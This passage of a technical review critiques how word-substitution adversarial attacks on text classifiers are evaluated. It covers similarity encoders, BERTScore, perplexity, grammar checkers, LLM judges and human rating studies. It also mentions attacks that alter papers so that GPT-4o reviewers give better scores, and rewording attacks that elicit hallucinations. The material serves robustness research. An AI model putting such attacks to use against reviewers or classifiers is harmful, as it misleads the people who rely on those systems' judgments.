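| BAE | USE | 15-word window | text before the latest swap | 0.936 |
| CLARE | USE | 15-word window | original | 0.7 |
| A2T | DistilBERT | 15-word window | original | 0.9 |
| BERT-Attack | USE | whole text | original | varies, at most 0.7 |

These minimums are not directly comparable. BAE's 0.936 is not necessarily stricter than TextFooler's 0.878, because BAE compares two versions that differ by a single swap. Comparing whole texts also raises the score, because one replaced word matters less among 200 words than among 15. It is also unclear which texts TextFooler compares. Jin and colleagues write that it compares each new version with the original, but their pseudocode uses the partly altered text instead of the original.

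Chiang and Lee tested whether USE similarity can identify bad replacements. They took the original versions of AG News items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten words at positions TextFooler had changed, using only one type of replacement at a time. They then measured the similarity in a 15-word window around the latest replacement.

When the replacements were frequent words chosen at random, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Chiang and Lee note that attacks often set their minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower, so some texts with random words could pass. Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms, and synonyms in the wrong sense scored the same as those in the right one. Other forms of the original word scored highest. Scores for the types of replacement overlapped so much that no single threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones.

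Chiang and Lee attribute this to training, since most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. Chiang and Lee repeated the test with two newer encoders, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which was trained on a billion pairs of texts, and the larger all-mpnet-base-v2, but neither could reliably filter out bad replacements. Two smaller models trained on human ratings of sentence similarity separated antonyms from synonyms better. One of them, the DistilBERT model that A2T uses, still could not distinguish the right sense of a word from the wrong one.

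### What the similarity scores show for BAE and BERT-Attack

For BERT classifiers, Garg and Ramakrishnan's tables contradict their claim that all four modes of BAE produce texts with higher average USE similarity than TextFooler's across models and datasets. The table below compares TextFooler with BAE-R, which only replaces words, and BAE-R+I, which also inserts them. Accuracy is the classifier's accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

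| Dataset | Accuracy, TextFooler | Accuracy, BAE-R | Similarity, TextFooler | Similarity, BAE-R | Similarity, BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 30.0% | 36.0% | 0.787 | 0.772 | 0.830 |
| Yelp reviews | 27.0% | 31.0% | 0.833 | 0.856 | 0.871 |
| IMDB reviews | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.856 |
| MR film reviews | 30.7% | 44.1% | 0.902 | 0.871 | 0.917 |
| MPQA opinions | 36.2% | 43.9% | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.766 |
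| Subj (subjective or objective) | 69.5% | 77.2% | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.875 |
| TREC questions | 42.8% | 37.2% | 0.866 | 0.824 | 0.825 |

BAE-R had lower similarity than TextFooler on five of the seven datasets and was the weaker attack on six. It was worse in both respects on four datasets. However, against the two older types of network that Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked, BAE-R had higher similarity on every dataset and was stronger in 13 of 14 comparisons. Their results therefore don't show that replacements from a language model generally give higher similarity.

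Garg and Ramakrishnan set a minimum similarity of 0.8 for BAE's filter, yet the BAE-R averages for Amazon and MPQA are below that. The averages could not be this low if every finished text had to reach 0.8 when compared with the complete original. A filter that compares each version with the one before it, as in TextAttack's version of BAE, would explain the low averages.

Adding insertions raised the similarity score on all seven datasets, and also raised it for both older types of network. But Garg and Ramakrishnan's human raters found the BAE-R+I texts less natural than the BAE-R texts and identified their sentiment correctly less often. An insertion leaves the original words in place and in order, which probably keeps the score high even when the new word is awkward. In the earlier example, "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" keeps every word of the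 original. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the disagreement between the score and the raters shows that USE has shortcomings as a measure of meaning.

BERT-Attack did better against TextFooler on this measure. The table gives Li, Ma and colleagues' results for BERT classifiers.

| Dataset | Words changed, BERT-Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Similarity, BERT-Attack | Similarity, TextFooler |
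|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 1.1% | 11.7% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Yelp reviews | 4.1% | 12.8% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| IMDB reviews | 4.4% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 15.4% | 22.0% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

BERT-Attack's similarity was higher on three datasets and equal on the fourth, IMDB. However, it also changed fewer words on all four, and similarity tends to fall with each replacement, so the higher scores do not show that its individual replacements were better. On IMDB, the equal similarity despite fewer changes suggests that each change lowered similarity slightly more.

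The SNLI results mentioned earlier are stronger evidence for this. In premises, BERT-Attack changed about 1.7 words and TextFooler about six, but their similarity scores were almost equal. In hypotheses, BERT-Attack changed fewer words but still had the lower similarity score. It seems to have moved the text further from the original per word changed, as expected of a method that proposes words because they fit the context.

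The four TextFooler similarities in the table are identical to those that Jin and colleagues had already published. If Li, Ma and colleagues copied them, different code may have produced the two columns, which is another reason for caution.

### BERTScore

BERTScore, which dates from 2019, compares two texts word by word using vectors that depend on the context. For each word in the original, a program finds the most similar word in the altered text, and it then does the same in the other direction. If the original has m words with vectors xᵢ and the altered text has n words with vectors yⱼ, the score F combines two averages:

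R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A word-substitution attack leaves most words unchanged. These match themselves almost perfectly, so the few replaced words have little effect on the average.

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered parts of scientific papers to obtain better reviews from large language models. They used BERTScore to compare the changed sentences with the originals. TextFooler's sentences scored 0.9885 and BERT-Attack's 0.9828, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that these attacks preserve the meaning.

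Their own examples raise doubts about this. In a 20-word sentence about a model that can help with "implicit relation discovery", BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit". The changed sentence could still get a high score. If the 19 unchanged words have an average cosine of 0.99 with their counterparts, and "implicit" and "explicit" have 0.85, the score is 0.983, even though the sentence now describes the opposite ability. TextFooler changed "The model" at the start of the same sentence to "The paragon", which makes little sense.

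Lin and colleagues also compared human-written reviews with each other. Pairs of reviews of the same paper had an average BERTScore of 0.840, while pairs of reviews of different papers scored slightly higher, at 0.847. A score of 0.85 can therefore reflect shared style and vocabulary alone, and most of the scale below it is unused for texts of this kind.

The ranking of the attacks is also odd. PuncAttack, which inserts punctuation into words, scored 0.9749, lower than either word-substitution attack. One of its changes turned "conjunction" into "c&onjunction", which looks like a typing error but leaves the meaning clear. BERT probably splits such a word into unfamiliar pieces with quite different vectors, so BERTScore can penalise a harmless misspelling more than a replacement that reverses the meaning.

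### Perplexity

Researchers use perplexity as a measure of fluency. The usual calculation takes the model's probability for each word given the words before it:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where n is the number of words. If the model gave every word a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. The table applies the formula to altered versions of "The restaurant service was poor". The probabilities are invented, and those of the first four words multiply to 0.00001.

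| Last word | Probability of the last word | Perplexity of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.12 | 15.3 |
| terrible | 0.02 | 21.9 |
| inferior | 0.006 | 27.8 |
| broke | 0.0002 | 54.9 |

Perplexity correctly ranks "broke" as the least natural choice. It also ranks "excellent" first, because it is calculated without the original text and so cannot detect a change of meaning.

Perplexity can also miss a wrong word in a long text. In the five-word sentence, using "broke" instead of "terrible" makes the perplexity 2.5 times as high. In a 200-word review, the same swap would raise it by only about 2%, ignoring any effect on the words that follow. An average over long reviews can therefore look good even if every review contains an obviously wrong word. The score also depends on the model and how it splits words, so figures from papers that used different models are not comparable.

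### Error counts from LanguageTool

LanguageTool is an open-source spelling and grammar checker. Researchers can compare the number of errors it finds in the original and altered text to see how many the attack added. TextFooler-Adj uses LanguageTool to reject changes that add errors.

Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool on AG News items in which it had found no errors. They changed third-person verbs such as "misses" to the base form, past-tense verbs to the "-ing" form, and all other verbs to the third-person form. This produced sentences such as "IBM to hires even more new workers" and "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". On average, they changed 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors. If each reported error corresponded to one wrong verb, LanguageTool missed more than three quarters of the wrong verbs.

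The test covers only one kind of mistake, and the clipped style of headlines may make verbs harder to check. But TextFooler-Adj needs a reliable check on verb forms, because its high similarity thresholds favour other forms of the original word. LanguageTool fails to reject many of the ungrammatical ones, so these errors pass both constraints.

LanguageTool may also report errors in unaltered text. In a test set of about 7,600 news items, only 1,039 passed without a reported error. If Chiang and Lee checked them all, LanguageTool reported errors in about 86% of these ordinary news items. Subtracting the original text's error count removes most of these reports, but it does not reveal errors that the program misses.

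### Using the same score twice

Many attacks use a score to choose their replacements and then report the same score as evidence of quality. TextFooler uses USE similarity to filter candidates and to choose among the successful ones, and Jin and colleagues report the average USE similarity of the results. Li, Ma and colleagues also use USE to filter out less similar texts and to measure the similarity of the rest.

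The problem is that a score combines the quality it is meant to measure with some error. If q is the true closeness in meaning and e is the encoder's error, the score is

s = q + e

An attack that picks the candidate with the highest similarity score tends to pick texts that the encoder scores too high, as well as texts that are close to the original in meaning. If two candidates are equally close, the attack picks the one with the more inflated score. The average score of the chosen texts will then overstate how close they are to the original, and this effect can grow as the attack compares more candidates.

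When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's similarity check, average USE similarity fell, but a filter that selects for USE similarity should raise that score whether or not the filter helps readers. When Li, Ma and colleagues let BERT-Attack use more candidates per word, USE similarity fell by less than 2%, which they take to mean that the candidates were all reasonable. Chiang and Lee's test suggests another explanation, since USE similarity stays high even with random words.

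Perplexity introduces a second kind of circularity. A masked language model proposes words that are probable in the sentence, and probable words lower perplexity. Contextual substitution therefore has an advantage over dictionary substitution on this measure, regardless of the quality of the texts. This makes two earlier results less informative: the rise in CLARE's perplexity with random words, and the masked model's lower perplexity than the nearest neighbours in Ni and colleagues' comparison.

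Scoring the texts with a different language model only partly solves the problem, because models that learn from similar text assign similar probabilities. Perplexity is still somewhat useful because readers also tend to find expected wording more fluent. It is better suited to comparing two contextual attacks than to comparing a contextual attack with a static one.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human ratings of its altered texts followed a different trend from the automatic evaluation. Its attack replaces words with a masked language model's predictions and can also delete words. Human evaluators judged that only 7% of the altered texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The paper suggests that the masked model caused many of the changes in meaning by proposing antonyms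 and other unsuitable words, and that deletions caused much of the nonsense. All the rated texts came from one dataset, and 96% of them targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, so they may be worse than the attack's usual output.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can also ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same thing or whether a text is fluent. *LBA* uses GPT-4o to judge whether an altered text still belongs to its original class and whether it reads like natural language. For an older attack called HQA-Attack, GPT-4o judged that 62% to 93% of the altered texts kept their class, depending on the dataset, and that 13% to 50% read naturally. *LBA* also reports how accurately people classified altered texts, which can help to check GPT-4o's judgments of class but not of naturalness.

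Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a stricter test of meaning. Their attacks reword a question so that a large language model gives an answer that its source documents don't support. A judge model decides whether the original question q entails the altered one q′, and whether q′ entails q. The two count as equivalent only if both are true:

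Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) ∧ Entail(q′ ⇒ q)

This test catches the antonyms that a sentence encoder misses, provided the judge answers correctly. If applied literally, it would also reject some good substitutes. Replacing "terrible" with "poor" in "The restaurant service was terrible" would fail because terrible service is poor, but poor service need not be terrible. Replacing "salmon" with "fish" would fail for the same reason.

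The judge is too slow to check every candidate in attacks that try thousands of them. For two of the attacks, Sharma and colleagues therefore take replacements from BERT and filter them by sentence-encoder similarity, much as BAE does, and use the judge only on the results. In another attack, called PAIR, a language model rewrites the whole question and a judge checks each attempt. The reward is

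R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq)

where S_hall measures how unfaithful the answer is, S_eq is 1 if the judge considers the questions equivalent and 0 if not, and λ is a large number. The attack thus searches for rewordings that satisfy a judge, and a judge then evaluates the results. If both make the same mistakes, the circularity of the older scores returns.

Sharma and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 150 examples. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was 0.680 between the judge and one annotator, 0.639 between the judge and the other, and 0.634 between the two annotators, so the judge agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. This evidence is better than that for most of the older measures, but agreement on a sample does not rule out errors that an attack could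 exploit.

Two other studies checked language-model judges on ordinary generated text. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model scored outputs for grammar and sense, and its verdicts matched human labels for 80.9% of 100 outputs. Given the small sample, the true figure could plausibly be from about 73% to 89%. Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other 73.4% of the time, so the choice of judge can affect the result. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found sufficient agreement between a judge and human raters on fluency, but less on whether a text followed its instructions. The judge often accepted texts that merely elaborated on the instruction, which the human raters considered faulty.

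Altered texts may be harder to judge than ordinary ones because word substitutions can mislead the model judging them. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, TextFooler raised the total score that GPT-4o gave a paper by at least one point in 92% of cases. The total is the sum of eight scores, each on a scale of about 1 to 10, so one point is a small change. GPT-4o's scores also vary somewhat from run to run, and the attack kept the best result from about 50 queries, so part of the rise may be chance. These attacks targeted GPT-4o directly. An attack on a BERT classifier is not designed to mislead a separate judge, but if its replacements happen to mislead both models, the judge will report a change of class where a human reader would see none.

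## Human ratings reported by the attacks' own authors

The papers that introduced TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE all report human ratings. Raters judged a contextual attack and a static one under the same conditions only in the BAE and CLARE studies, so those two studies compare the two sources of words most directly.

### Grammar, label and similarity

Jin and colleagues set human raters three tasks, using 100 MR film reviews that TextFooler had altered to mislead an LSTM and 100 SNLI sentences that it had altered to mislead BERT. Two native English speakers, who had passed a trial batch, completed each task. The human evaluation of BERT-Attack later followed much of the same procedure.

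Raters scored the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences from 1 to 5. The originals provide a baseline, since raters seldom give full marks even to unaltered text. On MR, the originals averaged 4.22 and the altered sentences 4.01; on SNLI, they averaged 4.50 and 4.27. These averages don't show how the errors are spread across sentences. A drop of 0.21 over 100 sentences could mean that 21 sentences lost one point each, or that seven lost three points each and became hard to read.

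The raters also assigned a class to each sentence in the mix. They gave the altered sentence the same label as its original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. A pair therefore counts as a match even if the raters misjudged both versions in the same way.

To judge meaning, the raters compared each altered sentence with its original and scored it as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. For 100 sentences, an average of 0.91 could come from 91 similar and nine dissimilar ones, or from 82 similar and 18 ambiguous ones.

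### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Morris and colleagues object to asking raters about similarity because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Only three of the sentence's 13 words changed, so a rater could fairly call the two versions similar, although the second no longer praises the film.

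Morris and colleagues recommend asking raters about the change itself. In their own survey, crowd workers saw both versions with the differences highlighted and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An altered text passes if its average rating is at least 4, and TextFooler's output averaged below that. They do not report ratings of the same texts using both this statement and one with the word "similar", so it is unclear how much that word inflates the scores.

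They recommend checking grammar by showing raters both versions and asking whether the changes introduced errors. For naturalness, they prefer a yes-or-no question about whether a computer has altered the text. If half the texts are altered, raters who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time, so the results can be compared with 50%.

### BAE and TextFooler

Garg and Ramakrishnan took 100 texts from each of three datasets and mixed them with the altered versions that had misled a BERT classifier. Three annotators judged the sentiment of every text. The table shows how often they gave the correct label.

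| Dataset | Original | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.7% | 79.1% | 85.2% | 83.8% |
| IMDB | 90.3% | 83.1% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| MR | 93.3% | 82.0% | 84.6% | 82.4% |

Annotators identified sentiment more accurately in texts altered by BAE-R, which only replaces words, than in texts altered by TextFooler. This was true on all three datasets, but the difference on IMDB was only 1.2 points. BAE-R+I, which also inserts words, did worse than TextFooler on IMDB. Every attack lowered the annotators' accuracy, so some of the altered texts probably no longer expressed the original sentiment clearly.

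The same annotators rated naturalness from 1 ("Sure adversarial sample") to 5 ("Sure original sample"). They first read 50 other original texts to learn what the data looked like. On Amazon reviews, the originals averaged 4.26, TextFooler's texts 3.17 and BAE-R's 3.91. On IMDB, the averages were 4.35, 3.41 and 3.89. BAE-R closed about two thirds of the gap between TextFooler and the originals on Amazon, and about half of it on IMDB. It also scored higher than TextFooler on MR.

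The instructions for the naturalness question told annotators to consider both grammar and how likely the text was to come from the original dataset. These criteria can conflict, since a customer review full of mistakes may look more typical of the data than a faultless sentence with an odd word. Garg and Ramakrishnan cite the ratings as evidence of better grammar, but they also attribute TextFooler's lower scores to unnaturally long and complex replacement words. That is a fault of word choice, and the ratings cannot separate it from grammar.

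The annotators did not compare altered texts with their originals, so these ratings reflect changes in meaning only if they affect sentiment. Changing "many delights" to "enough delights" would not count against BAE if the annotators still considered the comment positive. The shuffled set could contain up to four versions of the same sentence. An annotator who remembered one version could more easily spot the changed words in another, or recall the sentiment of a clearer version.

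### How much these samples can show

The number of altered texts was probably well below 100 per attack. The Amazon test set contains 100 texts, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 96% to 30% under TextFooler and to 36% under BAE-R, which implies about 66 successful attacks for TextFooler and 60 for BAE-R. The reported human ratings support this, because 95.7% accuracy on the original texts matches 287 correct answers out of 300, but no whole number of answers out of 300 gives the 79.1% reported for altered texts.

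A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ texts, is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For BAE-R and TextFooler on Amazon reviews, this gives

(0.852 − 0.791) ± 1.96 √( 0.852 × 0.148/60 + 0.791 × 0.209/66 ) = 0.061 ± 0.133

The true difference could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from 7 points in TextFooler's favour to 19 points in BAE-R's. The calculation treats the texts as a random sample and the two sets as independent, although many of the texts come from the same originals. It counts the three annotators' answers about a text as one observation, because people tend to have trouble with the same texts. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would shrink to 7.7 points, but the interval would still include zero. With one observation per text, reducing the margin to the size of the observed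 difference would take about 300 altered texts per attack.

BAE-R leads on all three datasets, by an average of 3.3 points. But the margin of error for that average is about 8 points, assuming the attacks succeeded on the sampled MR texts as often as on the whole MR test set.

The difference in naturalness, 0.74 points on Amazon reviews, is much less likely to be due to chance. Garg and Ramakrishnan do not report how much the ratings varied, but even if every rating had been either 1 or 5, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points.

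These intervals account only for the choice of texts, and three other annotators might have applied different standards. When Morris and colleagues asked ten crowd workers about each pair of texts, on average only about five chose the most common of the five possible answers. Independent researchers later ran much larger surveys, which depend less on the habits of a few raters.

### BERT-Attack and comparisons between papers

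Li, Ma and colleagues had three annotators judge 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. They used the majority vote as the human label and averaged the other scores.

| Texts | Label accuracy | Grammar | "Semantic" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 0.91 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| IMDB, altered | 0.85 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| MNLI, original | 0.90 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| MNLI, altered | 0.70 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

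The meaning of the semantic score is unclear. The unaltered texts scored about 4, but they should have received full marks if the score measured closeness to the original. The annotators may instead have been rating how much sense each text made.

The drop in label accuracy on MNLI is too large to result from the choice of texts, since the formula above gives an interval of 9 to 31 points. On about 30 of the 100 altered texts, most annotators did not choose the correct label. Li, Ma and colleagues explain that the two sentences in an MNLI pair share many words, and that changing these words makes the pair harder to judge. Some changes may also have altered the correct answer. In one published example, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", which is a different claim. On IMDB, the drop was 6 points with a margin of 9, so it could result from the choice of texts.

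Grammar scores fell by almost the same amount in both studies. TextFooler's adversarial texts scored 4.01 on MR, 0.21 below the originals' 4.22, and BERT-Attack's scored 3.7 on IMDB, 0.2 below the originals' 3.9. TextFooler's higher score is not evidence that it produces better English, because the original texts in its study also scored higher.

Even the drops in ratings can't be compared fairly, because the raters, texts and target models differed. TextFooler changed about three words in an average 20-word MR review to mislead an LSTM, while BERT-Attack changed about nine in an average 215-word IMDB review to mislead BERT. In a long review, a rater may overlook a few bad words that would ruin a single sentence.

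BAE and BERT-Attack also used different IMDB texts. BAE's averaged about 18 words, closer to the length of MR reviews than to that of BERT-Attack's IMDB reviews.

Label accuracy depends on how researchers combine annotators' answers. Garg and Ramakrishnan averaged over their three annotators, whereas Li, Ma and colleagues took the majority vote, which can correct one annotator's mistake. If three annotators were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the averaged accuracy would be 80%, but the majority would be right about 90% of the time. BAE-R's 84.3% and BERT-Attack's 85% on texts labelled IMDB are therefore not equivalent results. BERT-Attack's annotators did not rate a rival attack, so their ratings cannot be used to compare it with static substitution.

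### CLARE and TextFooler in pairs

Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of different scales by showing raters two altered versions of the same text. They chose 300 AG News items on which both CLARE and TextFooler had misled a BERT classifier. Five crowd workers saw each pair with the original and chose which version better preserved its meaning and which was more fluent and grammatical. To limit careless answers, the researchers used only the top-ranked 30% of the crowdsourcing service's workers in the United States.

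| Question | Preferred CLARE | Neutral | Preferred TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 56.1% | 28.1% | 15.8% |
| Fluency and grammar | 42.5% | 48.6% | 8.9% |

CLARE's 40-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues report a margin of error of 2.5 points for the 56.1%, which matches what 1,500 independent answers would produce. If each of the 300 pairs is counted as one observation, the margin rises to about 5.6 points, still far smaller than the lead.

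A preference shows only that the rater thought one text kept the original's meaning better than the other did; both may still have changed it. The neutral option covered pairs that preserved the meaning "equally well/badly", so a neutral rating could mean both texts did well or both did badly.

The instructions also required workers to ignore differences in names and numbers. In one baseball report, CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT", and TextFooler changed "San Diego Padres" to "Tome José Dodger". A newspaper reader would consider either change a serious error, but the workers had to disregard both. This rule probably affected the ratings of both attacks, since news items contain many names.

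In a separate task, workers sorted the altered items into the four AG News topics. They chose the correct topic for 68.0% of CLARE's texts and 70.1% of TextFooler's, a difference within the margin of error. They were right on only 71% of the original items, which Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute to overlap between categories such as business and technology. Readers can also often recognise the topic of a badly written item, such as the altered headline in the task beginning "BT to Procure Infonet in Deals Amounting About", which is clumsy but still identifiable as business news. TextFooler could therefore match CLARE on label preservation despite doing clearly worse on fluency.

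The pairs do not isolate the effect of choosing words with a language model, because CLARE can insert and merge words as well as replace them. It also changed only about three words in an item of average length, compared with 11 for TextFooler, so workers might have preferred CLARE's version even if its individual changes were no better.

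## Independent studies with human raters

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed earlier work and reported that no paper introducing an attack had people rate more than two attacks. Their own study covered nine. They recruited 378 adults, 178 through LinkedIn and university networks and the rest through Prolific, a paid survey service.

The researchers ran the attacks in the TextAttack library against sentiment classifiers based on DistilBERT. The texts were film reviews from IMDB and MR and business reviews from Yelp. From the 25,283 altered texts that fooled the classifiers, the researchers selected 3,168, none longer than 50 words, and tried to cover the full range of changes up to 40% of the words.

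Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five originals, one at a time. The originals came from other reviews, so nobody saw two versions of the same text. Participants judged each text's sentiment, rated how clear its meaning was from 1 to 4, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then tried to pick out the changed words in four more altered texts, knowing how many each contained. Afterwards, they compared each of these texts with its original.

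Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals but 71.9% of the altered texts. They thought a computer had altered 21.4% of the originals and 60.3% of the altered texts. The table gives the results for each attack. FGA is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, IGA is another genetic algorithm, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its first author. PSO is the HowNet attack with particle swarm optimisation.

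| Attack | Source of candidates | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Changed words found | Texts with added errors | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | counter-fitted vectors | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 47.0% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | counter-fitted vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 43.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
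| FGA | counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 34.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 48.0% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 55.4% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | RoBERTa, word hidden | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 16.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |

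Participants labelled the output of the four attacks that use counter-fitted vectors almost as accurately as the original texts, with no statistically significant differences. Accuracy was significantly lower for the other five attacks, including PWWS and PSO, which use static sources. In this study, label preservation therefore depended more on whether an attack took its candidates from vectors that separate antonyms than on whether it used the sentence's context to generate them.

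Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the results for BAE and CLARE are close to random guessing, since there are only two classes. But participants need not have been guessing. Suppose that they recognise the sentiment a text expresses 88.8% of the time, as they did with the originals, and that an attack reverses the sentiment of a share a of its texts. The share of correct labels is then

0.888(1 − a) + 0.112a

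Participants labelled 55.4% of BAE's texts correctly, which would be expected if BAE had reversed the sentiment of about 43% of them. If BAE never reversed the sentiment but made some texts so unclear that participants had to guess, about 86% of its texts would have to be unclear. Reversal fits the clarity ratings better, because BAE and CLARE scored slightly above the average of 2.60. PWWS had the lowest clarity rating, yet participants labelled three quarters of its texts correctly.

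BAE and CLARE did better on the qualities that depend on how well a word fits its context. Only FGA aroused less suspicion than either, and no attack added errors to fewer texts. Participants found the changed words less often in the output of the three language-model attacks than in that of any static attack, though FGA came close. BERT-Attack, which omits a word-class filter as unnecessary, added errors to the largest share of texts.

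### A probable reversal in the grammar results

Participants also judged the grammar of altered texts without seeing the originals, and these results are odd. According to the published figures, 53.8% of CLARE's texts contained errors, the highest rate for any attack, compared with 23.7% of BERT-Attack's, the lowest. But when participants compared texts with their originals, CLARE added errors least often and BERT-Attack most often. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.91. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that participants were less suspicious of texts with errors, and that they noticed fewer errors when an attack had changed more words. LanguageTool, however, detected more errors in texts with more changes.

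A reversed scale would explain all of this. Participants answered the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so counting "yes" as a report of errors would reverse the results. If that happened, participants suspected 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered grammatical. Dyrmishi and colleagues' conclusion that grammar has little to do with naturalness would then be wrong.

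The question about added errors is clearer, because a "yes" means that the attack introduced errors. Participants reported added errors in 40.6% of texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. This agrees with Chiang and Lee's finding that LanguageTool misses many mistakes.

### The number of changed words and the readers' English

Participants found texts with more changed words more suspicious, less clear, and further from the original meaning. This affects comparisons with FGA and IGA, which never change more than 20% of the words, whereas most of the rated texts from the other attacks had more changes than that. This limit may partly explain why FGA's texts raised little suspicion.

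Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and label accuracy. Several near-synonyms may leave a short review's sentiment intact, but one antonym can reverse it. Limiting the number of changes therefore makes a text look more natural but does little to preserve its label.

The participants' command of English made little difference to how accurately they labeled the altered texts. Those with limited working proficiency correctly labeled 72.4% of them, those with professional proficiency 72.6%, and native or bilingual speakers 70.7%. People with professional proficiency most often judged the altered texts to be computer-altered, doing so for 64.6% of them, compared with 57.0% for native or bilingual speakers.

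### Ratings of single substitutions

A reader who sees a whole text may overlook a bad replacement. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) therefore asked crowd workers about one replacement at a time. They attacked BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp with four attacks from TextAttack. For each attack, they showed 100 pairs of original and replacement words without context, and another 100 in an 11-word stretch of the text with the changed word highlighted.

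Workers rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each pair without context, and five rated it with context. The table gives the average score and the percentage of pairs that scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, words alone | Above 5, in context |
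|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

All the averages are below the neutral score of 4. Context lowered the average for both static attacks, especially PWWS, which often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. It slightly raised the averages for BERT-Attack and BAE, as expected, since both use BERT to choose words that fit the sentence. Their replacements still scored worse than TextFooler's because their averages without context were so low. The samples are small, and the pairs shown with and without context were different, so these small rises could be due to chance. In context, TextFooler's share of good replacements was 17 points higher than BERT-Attack's, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

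BAE scored lowest even though it had the highest minimum sentence similarity, at 0.936. BERT-Attack's minimum in the library is 0.2. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 50 predictions from a masked language model are not usable as a candidate set unless they are also tested for word similarity.

Crowd workers can also misunderstand the question. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context. They also used control pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers to them.

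To estimate how many complete attacks preserve the meaning, they count an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it is valid. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, the share of valid texts is approximately

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ

Each TextFooler replacement has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), so a text with three replacements has a 1.4% chance. If a valid replacement needs an average score of at least 5, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful texts are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's.

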